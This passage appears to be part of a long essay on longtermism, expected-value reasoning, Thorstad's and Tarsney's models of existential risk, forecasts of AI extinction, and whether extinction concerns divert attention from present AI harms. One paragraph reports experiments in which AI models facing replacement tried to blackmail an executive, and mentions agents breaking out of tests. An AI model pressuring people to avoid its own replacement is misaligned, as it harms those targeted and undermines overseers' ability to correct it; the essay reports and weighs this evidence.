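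The effect of ignoring tiny probabilities also depends on how people group their decisions. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive reduces the driver's risk of death by about one in a billion. Someone who ignores chances that small has no reason to wear one. But over 500,000 miles, wearing a seat belt reduces her risk by about one in 2,000, which she would probably take seriously.

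### One donor and the whole effort

Greaves and MacAskill ask readers to choose between saving 1,000 people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, but they concede that it seems at least permissible to save the 1,000. They think there has been too little research to settle whether such cases defeat the argument for strong longtermism. They tentatively conclude that the cases do not, partly because the alternatives to fanaticism have such serious drawbacks.

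Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that the probabilities are small enough to make longtermism fanatical, at least for society as a whole. On their cautious assumptions, spending $1 billion on AI safety has one chance in 100,000 of averting a catastrophe. People reasonably take precautions against much smaller risks, such as the one-in-a-million chance of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride. But on the same assumptions, a $10,000 donation has only one chance in ten billion of averting a catastrophe, and they admit that it is less clear whether the charge of fanaticism fails for an individual donor.

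Yudkowsky has disclaimed "all forms of Pascalian reasoning" about existential risk. He thinks the danger from AI is large, and that if a project has only a tiny chance of affecting humanity's fate, people should look for one with a better chance. He also objects that an argument that works however small the probability is makes people indifferent to evidence. He accepts that an extra dollar raises the probability of success only slightly, as must be true of any large effort that either succeeds or fails, but he considers this Pascalian only if the whole effort has a tiny chance of success.

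The probability of a catastrophe therefore differs from the probability that a particular person prevents it. The table keeps Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion averts 1% of catastrophes.

| Risk of catastrophe | Chance that $1 billion averts it | Chance that $10,000 averts it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 million |

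The expected value of a gift depends on how likely it is to prevent a catastrophe, so a high risk of catastrophe isn't enough to justify giving. If AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone, but spending all the money in the world had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing this, a donor who gave because of the astronomical stakes would be reasoning like the victim in Pascal's mugging.

However, a donor's chance of making a difference can be small for a different reason from the mugger's. The EA Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risk to voting. One voter in a large country may have one chance in ten million of deciding an election, but the voters together are certain to decide it. Similarly, 100,000 gifts of $10,000 add up to $1 billion, which would have one chance in 1,000 of averting a catastrophe if the risk is 10%. If 100,000 people gave their wallets to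 muggers who told Bostrom's story, their combined chance of a payoff would be hardly higher than one person's, because every promise depends on the same unlikely magic.

It therefore makes more sense to compare the mugging with the whole AI safety effort than with one donor's gift. A follower of Monton can object that a donor controls only her own gift. But a voter also controls only her own vote, and few people think voting is irrational for the same reason as paying the mugger.

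### Bankman-Fried's bets

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was unusually willing to accept whatever expected value implied. In an interview in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play if the second Earth was as valuable as the first. He still defended the gamble when Cowen asked about playing double or nothing repeatedly.

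Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. After ten rounds, the prize is 1,024 Earths and the gamble is worth 1.22 Earths in expectation, but the chance that anything is left is only about 1 in 840. A player who never stops is practically certain to lose everything.

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022 when customers tried to withdraw their money. It couldn't pay them because billions of dollars of their deposits had gone to his trading firm, Alameda Research. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that he had said he would be willing to flip a coin that might destroy the world, as long as the world would be more than twice as good if he won.

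The collapse illustrates what is likely to happen to someone who repeatedly stakes everything, and how many other people he can ruin. It doesn't show that expected value is the wrong guide, because maximising expected money is different from maximising expected good. Suppose Bankman-Fried had $500 million for a neglected field, all other donors combined had another $500 million, and each doubling of the field's money produced the same amount of progress, as 80,000 Hours assumes. If he bet his half at double or nothing, winning would raise the total from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, a gain of 0.58 of a doubling, while losing would halve the total, undoing a full doubling. With a 51% chance of winning, his expected gain would be 0.30 of a doubling and his expected loss 0.49, so someone who maximised expected good would refuse the bet.

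The worst thing he did, gambling with customers' deposits without their consent, also had little to do with the odds. It would have been wrong even if the bets had paid off. No one can tell from one case how far his philosophy led him to commit fraud, since plenty of people have committed fraud without such a philosophy.

His imaginary game also differs from a donation to AI safety. He was willing to risk the world for the chance of a better one, while the donor gives up some money to make a catastrophe less likely. A company that builds superintelligence because success would be so valuable, despite a serious risk of killing everyone, is taking a gamble much closer to his.

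## Whether the estimates can bear the weight

Someone who accepts total utilitarianism and follows expected value even when the chance of success is small still needs three figures: how much value the future would hold, how likely a catastrophe is, and how much her money or work would reduce the risk. Greaves and MacAskill multiply these, so if any figure is a thousand times too high, the result is too. Some critics think the usual estimates of the future's length are wrong by more than that.

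### A dangerous world has a short future

Many people who work on existential risk think it is high. Ord puts the total risk for this century at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that a high risk often makes prevention less valuable, though it seems to make it more so.

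He starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity has a chance of 1 − *r* of surviving one century, (1 − *r*)² of surviving two, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth only 4*v*, or four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

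Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* but can't change the risk in later centuries. Humanity's chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for what may follow, or *v*/*r* in total, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*. For example, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth lowers it to 18%, which adds two percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5*v*, a gain of 0.1*v*. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain only *v*.

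The risk cancels out because a higher risk leaves more to prevent but also shortens the future that prevention saves. Halving a risk of 20% is worth exactly as much as halving a risk of 2%. But a cut of a fixed absolute size is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 0.2%, but 0.005*v* when it is 20%.

This removes the astronomical numbers without necessarily removing the case for AI safety. Suppose a century contains ten billion lives, AI accounts for half of a 20% risk, and $1 billion averts 1% of AI catastrophes, as Greaves and MacAskill assume. The money then cuts the total risk by 0.5% of its size, which is worth 50 million lives at $20 each. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake it would have been worth 100 billion, but $20 is still far less than the $4,000 that bednets cost per life. (This calculation isn't Thorstad's, though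 he accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth paying for just to protect people alive today.)

Later centuries may be more valuable than this one, because more people may be alive and they may live better. Thorstad considers two kinds of growth, one in which the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one and another in which it is worth a hundred times as much. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk.

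| Growth in value | Risk 20% a century | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% | Risk 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| In proportion to time | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |
| With the square of time | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* | 5 million *v* |

Growth helps enormously if the risk is low, but hardly at all if it is 20%. Reducing the risk in every future century doesn't help a pessimist much either. In the model without growth, a 10% cut in every century is worth five-ninths of *v*, and even a 90% cut is worth only 45*v*.

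### The time of perils

A pessimist can recover the astronomical value by supposing that the risk is high now but will soon fall very low and stay there. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's. The next table again shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, this time if the risk is 20% a century during the perilous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
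|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

The perils have to be short as well as temporary. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

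Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, 10¹⁴ future lives, equals ten billion lives a century for 10,000 centuries. With a constant risk of extinction, humanity can expect to last that long only if the risk is about 0.01% a century. For someone who puts today's risk at 20% a century, it would have to fall by a factor of 2,000 to reach that level.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, for example by uniting so that countries act for everyone's benefit. But China and India each already contain over 15% of the world's people, so uniting with everyone else would multiply the number of people each of their two governments cares about by less than seven, far short of 2,000.

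Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000. A superintelligence able to take over the Earth could probably overpower a colony on Mars too. The distances between stars might offer more protection, but only after many millennia.

Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people become richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this spending eventually drives the risk towards zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous. Ord, for example, opposes developing ways to deflect asteroids because people could also use them to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.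 The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, though each country would rather leave the expense to others.

The argument that matters most for AI safety is that a superintelligence with good goals would end the perils itself. It might detect engineered germs before they spread, keep countries from fighting, and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. If it arrived this century, the period of peril would be short, and because a machine needn't age or change its goals, the safety might last. Forethought's *Better Futures* similarly argues that the course of civilisation will probably soon become hard to change, partly because people will have more control over the future.

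Thorstad doesn't answer this argument in either version of the paper, saying that it raises too many questions about AI to settle there. In his summary for effective altruists, he limits his claim to arguments that don't appeal to AI. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* he does attack one idea that would support the argument, that self-improving machines will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He argues that this assumes too much about how fast intelligence can grow, since fifty years of rapidly improving hardware have brought diminishing gains. If he is right, a machine able to secure humanity's future may take much longer to arrive, but it could still end the perils within a few centuries.

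Someone who finds this argument weak may still have to take it into account. If she gives a 1% chance to two centuries of peril followed by a risk of 0.01%, that possibility alone makes a 10% cut worth 1.6*v*, or 16 times its value in the model without growth. Thorstad's result therefore refutes the combination of a high permanent risk and an astronomical future, but it has less force against someone who is unsure whether the risk will fall.

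### Three mistakes in the calculation

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to published estimates. One mistake is to confuse the risk over humanity's whole future with the risk in a single period. Bostrom valued a cut in existential risk of one millionth of one percentage point by assuming it would secure a future of about a billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even one chance in 100 million of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk in every century below about two in a million, which making the present century slightly safer would not achieve.

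Another mistake is to ignore background risk, the danger from everything except the threat someone is working on. Preventing a pandemic doesn't save a million years of human history if AI or nuclear war is likely to end humanity within a few centuries.

The third concerns population. Many estimates assume that the human population will stay at its present size or grow to fill whatever space it can reach, but people in rich countries have been having too few children to replace themselves. If each generation were a quarter smaller than the last, eight billion people would become about 450 million after ten generations. Thorstad concludes that correcting all three mistakes might reduce the value of preventing extinction enough to threaten the moral case for giving it priority.

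### How long an achievement lasts

In Thorstad's model, later dangers shorten the future that a donor saves. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* also considers events that would have made the donor's help unnecessary. Suppose humanity survives the next thousand years because of her gift. A later catastrophe could still destroy humanity. Or, if humanity had died out without her gift, another intelligent species might eventually have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere. After either kind of event, her gift no longer makes a difference.

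If such events happen at a rate of *k* a year, the probability that her achievement lasts *t* years is *e*⁻ᵏᵗ. When humanity stays on Earth, the expected value of the gift is roughly:

(increase in the probability of survival × value of each year) ÷ *k*

In a very cautious estimate, Tarsney supposes that all of humanity's labour for a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. Since $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour, it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The same money spent on health programmes in poor countries buys about 10,000 years of healthy life.

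On these assumptions, preventing extinction does more good than the health programmes only if *k* is below 0.000000012, which means less than one event every 83 million years. Tarsney thinks the evolution of another intelligent species could by itself happen more often than that. If humanity starts settling other stars in a thousand years, the number of stars it reaches grows with the cube of time, and preventing extinction does more good even with one event every 7,400 years.

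However, Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions imply that $1 million lowers the risk by 10⁻⁸, half a million times Tarsney's figure. With their figure in his model, preventing extinction beats the health programmes even if humanity never leaves the Earth, as long as such events happen less often than about once every 170 years. How much the money lowers the risk therefore matters as much as the length of the future, and nobody has good evidence for how much it does.

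Tarsney doesn't think a donor should rely on a single guess for each number. He gives space settlement a probability of at least one in 1,000. If settlement happens, he gives the same probability to nullifying events being as rare as one every million years, and a probability of one in a million to each star supporting 10²⁵ simulated happy lives. With these probabilities and an assumption about the speed of travel, the $1 million does at least 160 billion times as much good as the health programmes. One reviewer of the paper thought the more extravagant assumptions might have a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considers overconfident.

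Almost all of the advantage comes from scenarios with a joint probability of about one in a trillion, and the donor also has only a tiny chance of affecting humanity's survival. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives but may depend on fanaticism. The case depends less on fanaticism for people who think these scenarios are likely and that $1 million can do much more than he supposes.

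### Effects that nobody can foresee

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that nobody would base a choice on a forecast more than a few centuries ahead. Tarsney, who quotes him, adds that experts' political and economic forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach, even within a few years. Philosophers call the resulting problem cluelessness.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of uncertainty about an action's long-term effects. Helping a stranger across the road may delay a driver, change when he and his wife conceive a child, and so change who lives in every later generation. But not helping could have equally vast effects, and nobody has any reason to expect one set of effects to be better, so we can ignore them. The harder kind arises when people have conflicting reasons to expect better or worse effects. Bednets save children, which may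 increase the population or lead parents to have fewer children. A larger population could produce more inventions or put more pressure on the environment. These effects might matter more than the lives the nets save, and nobody knows how to weigh them.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much well-intentioned work on aligning AI systems speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Suppose some reasonable probabilities imply that a grant for such work lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, while others imply that it raises the risk by one in 200,000. A donor could average the two, but she doesn't know how much weight to give each.

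In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen considers a rule that forbids an option only if some other option is better on every reasonable set of probabilities. He argues that under this rule, a donor who cares about the long-term future may be free to fund wishes for sick children instead of malaria prevention. A longtermist can reply that preventing extinction can at least be expected to do good, because almost any good future requires survivors. But this supports the goal more than it supports any particular grant. Cluelessness is also not a reason to prefer bednets if their distant effects count too.

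### Pulling a speculative estimate towards a prior

Karnofsky gave a different reason for caution in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). Before looking at a project, a donor already has some idea of how much good projects usually do, which statisticians call a prior. She should combine it with the new estimate and give the estimate less weight the larger its likely error. If both follow a bell curve, the revised figure is:

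prior + (estimate − prior) × *P*² ÷ (*P*² + *E*²)

*P* is the spread of values among projects in general, and *E* is the likely error in the estimate. Suppose charities typically do one unit of good per dollar, with a spread of one. If a careful study finds that a project does five units, with a likely error of one, a donor should revise the estimate to three. If a rough calculation instead gives 1,000 units, 200 times as much, with a likely error of 1,000, she should revise it to 1.001, barely more than a typical charity achieves.

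Karnofsky's argument explains why GiveWell preferred charities with strong evidence, but the size of the correction depends on the prior. If the prior is a bell curve with a spread of one, a project worth 1,000 units is practically impossible before anyone has examined it. Effective altruists who think causes differ by factors of thousands would use a prior that allows for extreme cases, and would correct the estimate much less. They would still have to correct it, because the figure of a trillion lives for $100 is a guess rather than a measurement.

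### What researchers and forecasters estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers on this question, reported answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, even though their question covered only some of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

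The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events over months or a few years. The participants exchanged arguments before giving their final estimates. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived, so these figures leave out a future in which billions live under a machine's control.

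In a later project, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss the subject for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, so the groups still differed by a factor of more than 150. Torres reports that Yudkowsky puts the probability that superintelligence will annihilate humanity above 95%.

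Some of the disagreement may come from people imagining different dangers. Nielsen thinks that many people dismiss the risk because they find a rogue AI implausible, and that the deeper danger is the power superintelligence would give to anyone, including people who want to build terrible weapons.

### Whether such figures should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't rely on any of these estimates. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier journeys, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and observation. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor an established theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor think the forecasts are guesses that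 look more precise than they are.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that her extinction estimates are reliable, because forecasts of rare events are hard to check against outcomes. Suppose she gives a 1% probability to each of fifty unrelated disasters and none happens. If her estimates were right, there was about a 60% chance of that result, but it would also fit a true probability of one in a million for each disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones.

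Their argument is strongest against using a figure such as 5% as a term in a long multiplication, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. If nobody can defend 5%, nobody can defend 0.01% either, and a government that treats an unknown risk as zero is also guessing.

### What newer AI systems change

The survey and the tournament predate the much more capable AI systems of 2025 and 2026. In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI, on average, a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust estimates that depend on slow progress. But when the institute checked the early results, it found no clear relationship between how accurate people's short-term forecasts had been and how worried they were about extinction.

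Evidence about behaviour matters too. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments Anthropic published in June 2025, AI models managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Models from several developers often tried to blackmail him. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, so the experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but not that it is common. When an agent breaks out of a test or attacks outside systems without anyone having designed the situation to elicit it, that is stronger evidence that developers can't reliably control what they build.

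Even strong evidence may leave people with very different estimates. Suppose both groups in the eight-week discussion learn of an incident that is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The worried group should move from 20% to 33%, and the sceptics from 0.12% to 0.24%. Incidents also provide little evidence about what another $1 billion of safety research would achieve, and none about whether the risk would stay low for thousands of centuries afterwards.

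### Refusing to estimate

Defenders of these estimates reply that anyone who chooses between causes is already making one implicitly, and that stating it at least lets other people challenge it. A donor who gives $1 billion to bednets rather than AI safety will save about 250,000 lives. If she wants to save as many living people as she can, she is acting as though the same money would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by less than one in 32,000.

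This is a good reply to someone who rejects estimates only when they favour AI safety. But it applies only to people trying to maximise expected lives. Someone who compares individual claims, as Curran does, may choose bednets without any view about the size of the risk. The donor's choice also implies only that the effect is below some limit. She doesn't need a precise probability for that, and the limit gives her no reason to trust a calculation that multiplies a guess by 10²⁴.

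How precise an estimate has to be depends on the decision. Requiring AI companies to report dangerous incidents places little burden on them and could be worthwhile whether the risk is 0.12% or 20%. A ban on superintelligence lasting several decades might leave people alive today much worse off, so a government considering one needs a much better idea of which figure is closer to the truth.

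## Whether attention to extinction takes anything from present victims

We can find out what worrying about extinction takes from other people without knowing the precise risk of extinction. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Price (2024) discusses in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) claims that fear of extinction diverts money and policymakers' attention, and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

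*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda et al., 2025) questions each causal step in a common argument that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which distracts people from the harm AI does now. ChatGPT may instead have caused the investment, which may then have caused the fear of extinction. Even if talk of extinction did attract investors, it wouldn't follow that anyone cared less about present harms. It also matters who is supposed to be distracted, because readers, researchers, donors and legislators might react differently.

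### Public concern

The best evidence about readers comes from three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading differed in content but not in tone.

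Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how much the headlines about extinction changed the average rating. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction for the many hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
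| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction without consistently making them less worried about anything else. In the June study, every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it, but expected both to have about the same impact.

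The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. It didn't recur in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one of each kind. However, the June study included no Britons, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain alone.

These experiments measure opinions shortly after people read five headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. Participants can also give both dangers a high rating, while a newspaper's front page and a parliament's timetable have limited room. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots like people, concludes that the result counts against the simple theory that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise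 and regulators' attention.

### Research

Safety research has grown faster than ethics research. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

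The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled and their share of the total rose. If safety had pushed ethics out, at least that share should have fallen. Silva and Oduro report that ethics fell to 4.2% in 2025 at the seven general conferences on machine learning and language processing, but their totals imply an average of about 4.1% there over the six years, so the 2025 share was typical.

Ethics research might still have grown more if safety research hadn't existed, because a doctoral student who spends four years studying how a model represents facts can't spend them studying false arrests. But the number of safety papers is a poor measure of attention to extinction. Nearly three-quarters of them are about interpreting what happens inside models, attacking models to find weaknesses, or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 focus on controlling uncooperative systems,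 deception by AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons.

Silva and Oduro are more concerned with what safety researchers leave out. Eight of the 2,182 papers mention race in their abstracts, and none names Black communities. This is partly because the classification puts most research on social bias under ethics. But several of the ethics papers found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harm speakers of African American English. If the people who build the filters never read those papers, present victims lose something through neglect, even though no one took resources from them.

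There is good evidence that the fields of AI safety and AI ethics neglect each other. Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations stay within one field. They also measured how many co-authorships it takes to get from one researcher to another. Five or fewer connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are that close, so on this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

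Roytburg and Miller counted joint papers, not citations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, the better source on citations, found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. Neither study shows that one field gains at the other's expense, since two groups can ignore each other and both prosper.

### Money

No one publishes a complete account of what funders give to each field, but some large commitments give an idea of the scale.

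| Year | Ethics and public-interest work on AI | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $27 million for a new fund from the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network, Reid Hoffman and others | $30 million over three years from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI |
| 2023 | More than $200 million pledged by ten American foundations | About $46 million in Open Philanthropy grants |
| 2025 | $500 million over five years pledged by the Humanity AI coalition of foundations | About $570 million in grants from all funders |

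The figures aren't strictly comparable. The pledges cover several years and include work on education and culture as well as present harms, while most of the safety figures are estimates of a single year's grants. The table also leaves out government grants and general civil-rights budgets, like the one that paid for the American Civil Liberties Union's lawyers in the Detroit case.

Even so, the balance has shifted toward safety. In 2023 the foundations could match the largest safety funder, but Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, less than a fifth of what safety received in 2025. Funding for both has grown, so safety donors haven't caused an absolute fall in money for present harms.

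Whether AI safety money would otherwise have gone to AI's present victims depends on the donor. Most of it comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave surveillance and job losses lower priority in 2016. If it had never taken up AI safety, it would probably have spent more on its other large causes, which include malaria, farmed animals and pandemics. Funding AI safety may therefore deprive living people of a great deal of help, but those people are more likely to be children with malaria than victims of AI, such as people wrongly arrested.

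Work on extinction and work on present harms compete more directly for the support of governments and of donors who have already decided to spend money on AI. They also compete for researchers. Many authors in Roytburg and Miller's data had used terms from both fields and could presumably move between them as funding shifted.

### Law and institutions

Some safety advocates do want extinction to take priority over present harms, as their critics fear. In June 2023 an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance. According to Silva and Oduro, he replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter".

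Governments haven't consistently followed that order. Britain held a summit on the most advanced AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and set up an AI Safety Institute. On the summit's first day Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, announced the foundations' $200 million in a speech in London. In the speech she asked whether it isn't existential for a man's family when he is wrongfully imprisoned because of biased face recognition.

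In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or free speech. Bias had been part of the institute's early work, so critics can cite a real loss. But ministers also dropped the word "safety" and presented the change as a matter of national security and crime. They also gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, whose work includes AI-generated images of child abuse, which already harm people.

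Something similar happened in the United States in January 2025, when President Trump, who disliked regulation, revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. The order had required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models and had told agencies to guard against discrimination, so revoking it set back both causes.

Legislators have recently passed laws of both kinds:

- California in September 2025 and New York that December adopted laws that make the largest developers publish plans for preventing catastrophes and report serious incidents.
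- The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.
- A European Union directive on platform work requires a human being to take any decision to dismiss a worker or suspend her account. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

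California comes closest to showing a trade-off. Two weeks after Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on catastrophes, he vetoed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. But a year earlier, he had signed bills against sexual deepfakes and vetoed a stricter bill on catastrophic risk. Business groups had opposed both vetoed bills, which explains his decisions better than a limit on how many AI laws one state can pass.

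The critics have a stronger case about the rules companies write for themselves. Silva and Oduro note that most developers' safety frameworks specify what to do if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but have no equivalent provision for racial discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. A developer may deal with discrimination outside its safety framework, and *Brainrot* (2026) suggests that companies prioritize discrimination and hate speech because laws already cover them. This legal pressure protects people only where those laws exist and are enforced.

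### Ordinary harms that add up to a catastrophe

Some researchers think the choice between the two kinds of harm is partly false. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) suggests ways existing AI could make other existential risks worse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligence suddenly destroys or disempowers humanity, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

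Her example is set in 2040. Fabricated media have destroyed people's trust in what they see, insecure household devices give criminals a way into important networks, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer believe official information can't cooperate to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, although no single AI system in the story could have ended civilisation.

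Kasirzadeh acknowledges that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a disaster can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, and the world did recover. She gives no probability for her scenario, which requires many things to go wrong together.

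Safety researchers who accepted her account would have to stop treating social harms as separate and less serious. She asks them to study how these harms combine as carefully as they study the failures of a superintelligence. For someone like Yudkowsky, that would mean moving effort away from what he considers the main danger.

Ethics scholars would have to take the collapse of civilisation seriously and accept central controls on the most advanced systems. They would also risk repeating the mistake they attribute to longtermists. If harms matter because they contribute to a collapse, election propaganda will rank high and one man's false arrest will hardly count. To avoid this, they would have to insist that he has a claim against the police whether or not his arrest makes society more fragile.

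Work on shared technical problems demands less of safety researchers and ethics scholars because neither group would have to change its mind about possible people. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend studying how one field's safeguards interfere with the other's, and who is harmed when they do. Safety researchers would then have to test their filters on the people the filters affect, although only about 1% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's data involve human studies. Ethics scholars would have to do more technical work, such as making models resist attack. None of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as bridging the two fields addressed resistance to attack.

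### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A better experiment on public concern would make participants divide a fixed sum between legal help for victims of AI and research on preventing catastrophes. For months beforehand, one group would read news about extinction, another would read news about present harms, and a third would read neither. If the first group gave less to the victims than the third, then reading about extinction would have distracted them from present harms.

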